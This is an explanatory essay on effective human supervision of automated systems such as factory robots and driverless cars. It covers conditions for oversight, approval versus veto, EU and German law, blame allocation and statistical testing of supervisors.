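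Specialists in law, psychology, philosophy and computer science worked out the four conditions by argument, as a definition of effective supervision. Nobody has tested the conditions as a set, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each a particular job needs. They are mainly useful for diagnosing why supervision fails, because the remedy depends on which condition is missing. For example, a supervisor who is short of sleep needs a different remedy from one who lacks the power to intervene.

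### One supervisor and eight factory robots

Suppose a factory uses eight wheeled robots to carry crates of metal castings along an aisle that people also use. One employee has the title of robot supervisor. Her desk has a map, a status light for each robot and a stop button.

If a supervisor presses the stop button and the fleet software queues her request until the robot has finished its delivery, Sterz and colleagues call the button a pseudo-option, because it only seems to give her influence. If stopping a robot would halt the whole production line, she may hesitate to do it, but the option is still real. Even a button that works at once won't help if the screen shows her the danger only half a second before a collision, because she has too little time to use it.

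Even if the factory repairs the button, the status lights will still show only that each robot's software is running, not that dust has covered one robot's front sensor or that somebody has overloaded a crate. She needs only enough information to recognise a danger and choose an action that reduces it. She also needs to know the effects of her own commands, since a robot that stops suddenly on a ramp may drop its crate.

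Self-control means that the supervisor can decide on an action and carry it out. She may lack it in the eleventh hour of a shift, when she looks at an overloaded crate and fails to act. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles when the work is so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. Whoever designed such a job is at least partly at fault. Sterz and colleagues count hitting the stop button by reflex as self-controlled, even though the decision takes a fraction of a second.

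Her intentions can also conflict with the job. Suppose the factory pays her a bonus for deliveries per hour and makes her write a report each time she stops a robot, but never when she lets one continue. She has two reasons to let a doubtful crate through. Sterz and colleagues warn that having to justify decisions can make people more attentive but also discourage them from overriding the machine. The factory could drop the bonus and ask her to explain a random sample of her decisions, including both the times she stopped a robot and the times she let one continue.

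Meeting three of the conditions can't make up for failing the fourth. If each condition holds on 95% of dangerous occasions and they fail independently, all four hold on 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of them. In practice, failures probably cluster, because exhaustion can weaken the supervisor's knowledge, self-control and motivation at the same time.

### Approving every step

The factory might try to solve these problems by requiring the supervisor's approval before every trip. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a required approval to a gate and a veto to a switch. They define oversight as a kind of switch, so someone who only approves trips is part of the process and not a check on it. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, which Baum co-wrote, conclude that a gate passed as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight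 at all".

The practical part of this argument is hard to dispute. If the supervisor approves every trip whatever the screen shows, the robots make the same trips they would make without her, only later. The part about definitions is less convincing, because a supervisor who reads each plan and refuses the bad ones does reduce risk. Baum and Laux accept that one person can both approve steps and oversee the process, but warn that this creates bias and conflicts of interest. They suggest that someone outside the process also review the overall pattern of decisions.

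That reviewer could begin by counting the supervisor's refusals. If about 1 in 100 proposed trips is unsafe, a supervisor who checks 5,000 proposals properly should refuse about 50. If she has refused none, either she isn't checking or the robots propose fewer unsafe trips than the factory thought.

The study by Faas and colleagues shows how review work can turn into routine, though it didn't test approvals. For three months, eight tutors on a university statistics course each reviewed at least five of a chatbot's conversations with students every week. They found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. The organisers used the comments to change the chatbot only once. The tutors noticed that they were judging similar conversations in opposite ways, because nobody had decided exactly how the chatbot should behave.

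The researchers then improved the interface. The tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review, but they remained unsure whether their work mattered. A study of eight people and a chatbot is weak evidence about robot supervisors. Still, as Faas and colleagues point out, somebody with authority has to set the standard that an interface displays. This applies to the factory too, which has to decide how full a crate may be before the supervisor can judge whether one is too full.

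### Approval before acts that cannot be undone

The factory can make approval more meaningful by requiring it less often. Suppose the supervisor has one hour per shift to check plans. If the robots send her 600 requests, she has 6 seconds for each. If they send only the 12 that involve an irreversible action, such as tipping rejected castings into a furnace, she has 5 minutes for each.

Baum and Laux distinguish reviews by whether a person can intervene before a decision takes effect, however long the review takes. This distinction matters when a mistake can't be undone. If a robot takes a crate to the wrong machine, it can bring the crate back, and the factory loses only a little time. If it tips good castings into the furnace, they can't be recovered, and checking the log every evening can only improve the next day's work.

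A veto could also save them, but only if the supervisor is at her desk, has a working link and isn't busy with another robot. Approval is therefore the better choice when waiting does little harm and a mistake can't be undone. It works poorly when the delay itself causes damage, for example if a robot is carrying molten metal that will set while it waits.

Even with only 12 requests, the supervisor may simply accept the robot's judgement. As one remedy, Sterz and colleagues discuss having people form their own opinion before they see the machine's. In the factory, the screen could show her the crate and its batch number, ask whether the castings are scrap, and only then reveal the robot's answer. This seems to reduce the machine's influence somewhat, but it makes people less willing to accept the system.

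### What the law gives a supervisor

The main laws differ in how much power they give a supervisor and how much they leave to the company.

| Law | Her powers | Duties and limits | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Override the system's output or stop it safely | The maker must design for oversight, and the user must assign competent people | From December 2027 or August 2028, but not directly to machinery |
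| EU Machinery Regulation, supervisory function | Start or stop a mobile machine remotely, or move it to a safe position | She must be able to see the area, and the protective devices must work | From 20 January 2027 |
| German Road Traffic Act | Approve a manoeuvre, or switch off autonomous driving | She must respond to the vehicle's signals and contact passengers after an emergency stop | Since July 2021 |
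| United States | Largely up to the company | Vary by company and state | – |

Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems the law classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* summarises the aim as letting people monitor, interpret and override the system while staying aware that they may rely on it too much. The article also requires a stop button or a similar way to halt the system in a safe state. Sterz and colleagues find that these provisions cover power, knowledge and self-control but barely address intentions. They also point out that the article mentions understanding the system's output but not its input. In the factory, the supervisor could understand a robot's planned route and still not know that its sensor is dirty.

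Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies in practice point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. The factory's supervisor could appear correctly on such a chart even if her stop button did not work.

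In July 2026 the EU changed how these rules apply to robots. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules and took machinery out of their direct scope. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that this should spare manufacturers a second assessment of the same machine, and that the level of protection will depend on the requirements the Commission writes.

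The Commission has to carry over the section of the AI Act that contains Article 14 into the rules for robots, but the list of provisions doesn't include Article 26. Unless the Commission goes beyond that list, the rules will require a machine that someone can oversee, but won't include the AI Act's duty to choose a competent person and give her authority. General workplace safety law partly fills this gap because it still obliges employers to train people who use machines. The omnibus also weakened the AI Act's general training duty, so companies now have to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

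The new requirements will cover AI that serves a safety purpose. That would include a vision system that detects people in the aisle, but not software that only plans faster deliveries.

Section 3.2.4 of the Machinery Regulation's Annex III sets specific rules for autonomous mobile machines such as the factory's robots. HMS Networks, a maker of industrial communication equipment, expects this section to matter to manufacturers because the supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine remotely. That information must warn her of present or imminent dangers. She may use the supervisory function only to start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. She must also be able to see the area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices must be working. The machine must not run if the function is inactive.

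These limits protect people near the machine from a distant supervisor's mistakes, since she can't drive it by remote control. It is less clear how they affect instructions about the task, such as changing the order of deliveries. They also don't stop a company from giving one person more machines than she can watch.

Germany's Road Traffic Act requires every driverless vehicle to have a human technical supervisor. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to pass a fallen tree, it must propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre if it endangers nobody. The vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, and must enter a minimal risk condition instead. German law requires what American robotaxi companies have only promised, though this might not have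 stopped the vehicle in Austin, which was uncertain about the bus's signals.

In the United States, companies largely set their own standards for remote assistants. Markey (2026) wrote to the road safety regulator on 31 March that the companies' policies, standards and qualifications for these assistants vary widely, and asked it to investigate. The letter creates no legal duties. California went further in its 2018 rules for driverless testing, which required a remote operator to hold the right driving licence, monitor the car and be able to talk to its passengers. But an operator could meet the legal definition without being able to stop the car, the most basic power of a supervisor. The state was drafting new rules at the end of 2025.

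### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often blame the person nearest to a failure, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

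One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room made it look closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators received much of the blame for misunderstanding the situation, even though their instruments were misleading.

The four conditions provide a clear test of Elish's argument. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she has power, knowledge and self-control with regard to it. The factory supervisor who presses a stop button that does nothing is therefore not morally responsible for the collision that follows, even if her contract makes her responsible for safety.

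The Tempe crash is a harder case. Prosecutors charged the car's supervisor but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She deserved some of the blame, because she had a working brake and could have watched the road. But the criminal case left Uber's decisions unpunished, including those that had made her inattention more likely and more dangerous. Elish's argument is persuasive about this uneven division of blame.

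One reply to Elish is that without a named supervisor, nobody may have to answer for an accident. An accident can result from hundreds of small decisions about sensors, software, staffing and maintenance, and everyone involved can blame someone else. If one person has the authority to stop the robots and to refuse to start a shift, an injured worker can at least demand an explanation from her. In their theory of meaningful human control, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defend the related principle that it should always be possible to trace an outcome to at least one person who understands both the machine and her own responsibility for it.

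This reply works only if the supervisor's authority is real, and Elish objects to blame without control, so the two views are closer than they seem. They still differ over supervisors who have formal authority but would suffer for using it. After an accident, the company has an incentive to overstate the supervisor's powers. A written record of what she could stop, made before the accident and checked against what happened when she tried, would be better evidence than either side's later account.

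Naming a supervisor also doesn't necessarily excuse anyone else. According to Sterz and colleagues, several people can be responsible for the same risk. In Austin, the assistant can be responsible for saying "No" and the company for asking a question to which "No" had several meanings. German law requires the vehicle's keeper to insure the technical supervisor against liability, so she can be held responsible without having to pay every victim herself. HMS Networks notes that a factory can legally become a system's manufacturer, with a manufacturer's duties, if it adds a new type of machine that creates new hazards for the whole system.

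### Evidence that supervision works

A company can show that its supervision works by testing it. In the factory, somebody could load a crate past the limit with dummy weights, or cover a robot's sensor in a closed-off part of the aisle, and see what the supervisor does. The company should run the tests on ordinary shifts, including the last hour of the night, without telling her when to expect them. It should write down beforehand what counts as a fault and as a correct response. The manager whose bonus depends on deliveries should not run the tests.

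A few successes prove little. If supervisors catch all of n staged faults, the highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A supervisor who catches 20 out of 20 could therefore still miss 14% of such faults in the long run. With 60 out of 60, the limit falls to about 5%. To show a miss rate below 1%, a company needs about 300 staged faults without a miss. The formula assumes that the faults are equally hard to spot and that missing one doesn't affect the chance of missing the next.

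The company should measure response time from the first visible sign of trouble until the robot is in a safe state. It should record the average response time and how many responses came too late.

Staged tests cover only the faults somebody thought to stage. To find other missed faults, a second person can review a random sample of trips in which nobody intervened. Suppose the reviewer checks 500 of 10,000 such trips and finds 2 missed faults. That suggests about 40 missed faults across all 10,000. If the supervisors caught 60 faults in the same period, they caught about 60% of the total. But with only two cases to go on, the true number of missed faults could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 140. The company would have to review many more trips before relying on the estimate.

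The company also has to count wrong answers separately for each kind of question and answer. Suppose the robots ask the supervisor whether the aisle is clear, and it is clear 98% of the time. If she always answers "Yes", she will be right 98% of the time, even though she is wrong whenever someone is standing there. So the company has to measure how often she says "Yes" when the aisle isn't clear.

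Results from a quiet afternoon don't show what happens when the network fails and all eight robots call at once. If each call takes 45 seconds, the last robot waits 5 minutes and 15 seconds before the supervisor looks at it. That may be acceptable in a loading bay but not in front of a fire exit. The company should therefore stage such a rush and record the longest wait, the number of wrong answers and how hard the supervisor found the work.

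The company can't tell from these measurements how much the supervisor adds unless it also knows what the robots would have done without her. It can replay the same faults in a simulator with nobody intervening, then count the accidents she prevented and any that her commands caused. A software update can change which faults the robots handle themselves, so the company needs to repeat the tests after each major update.
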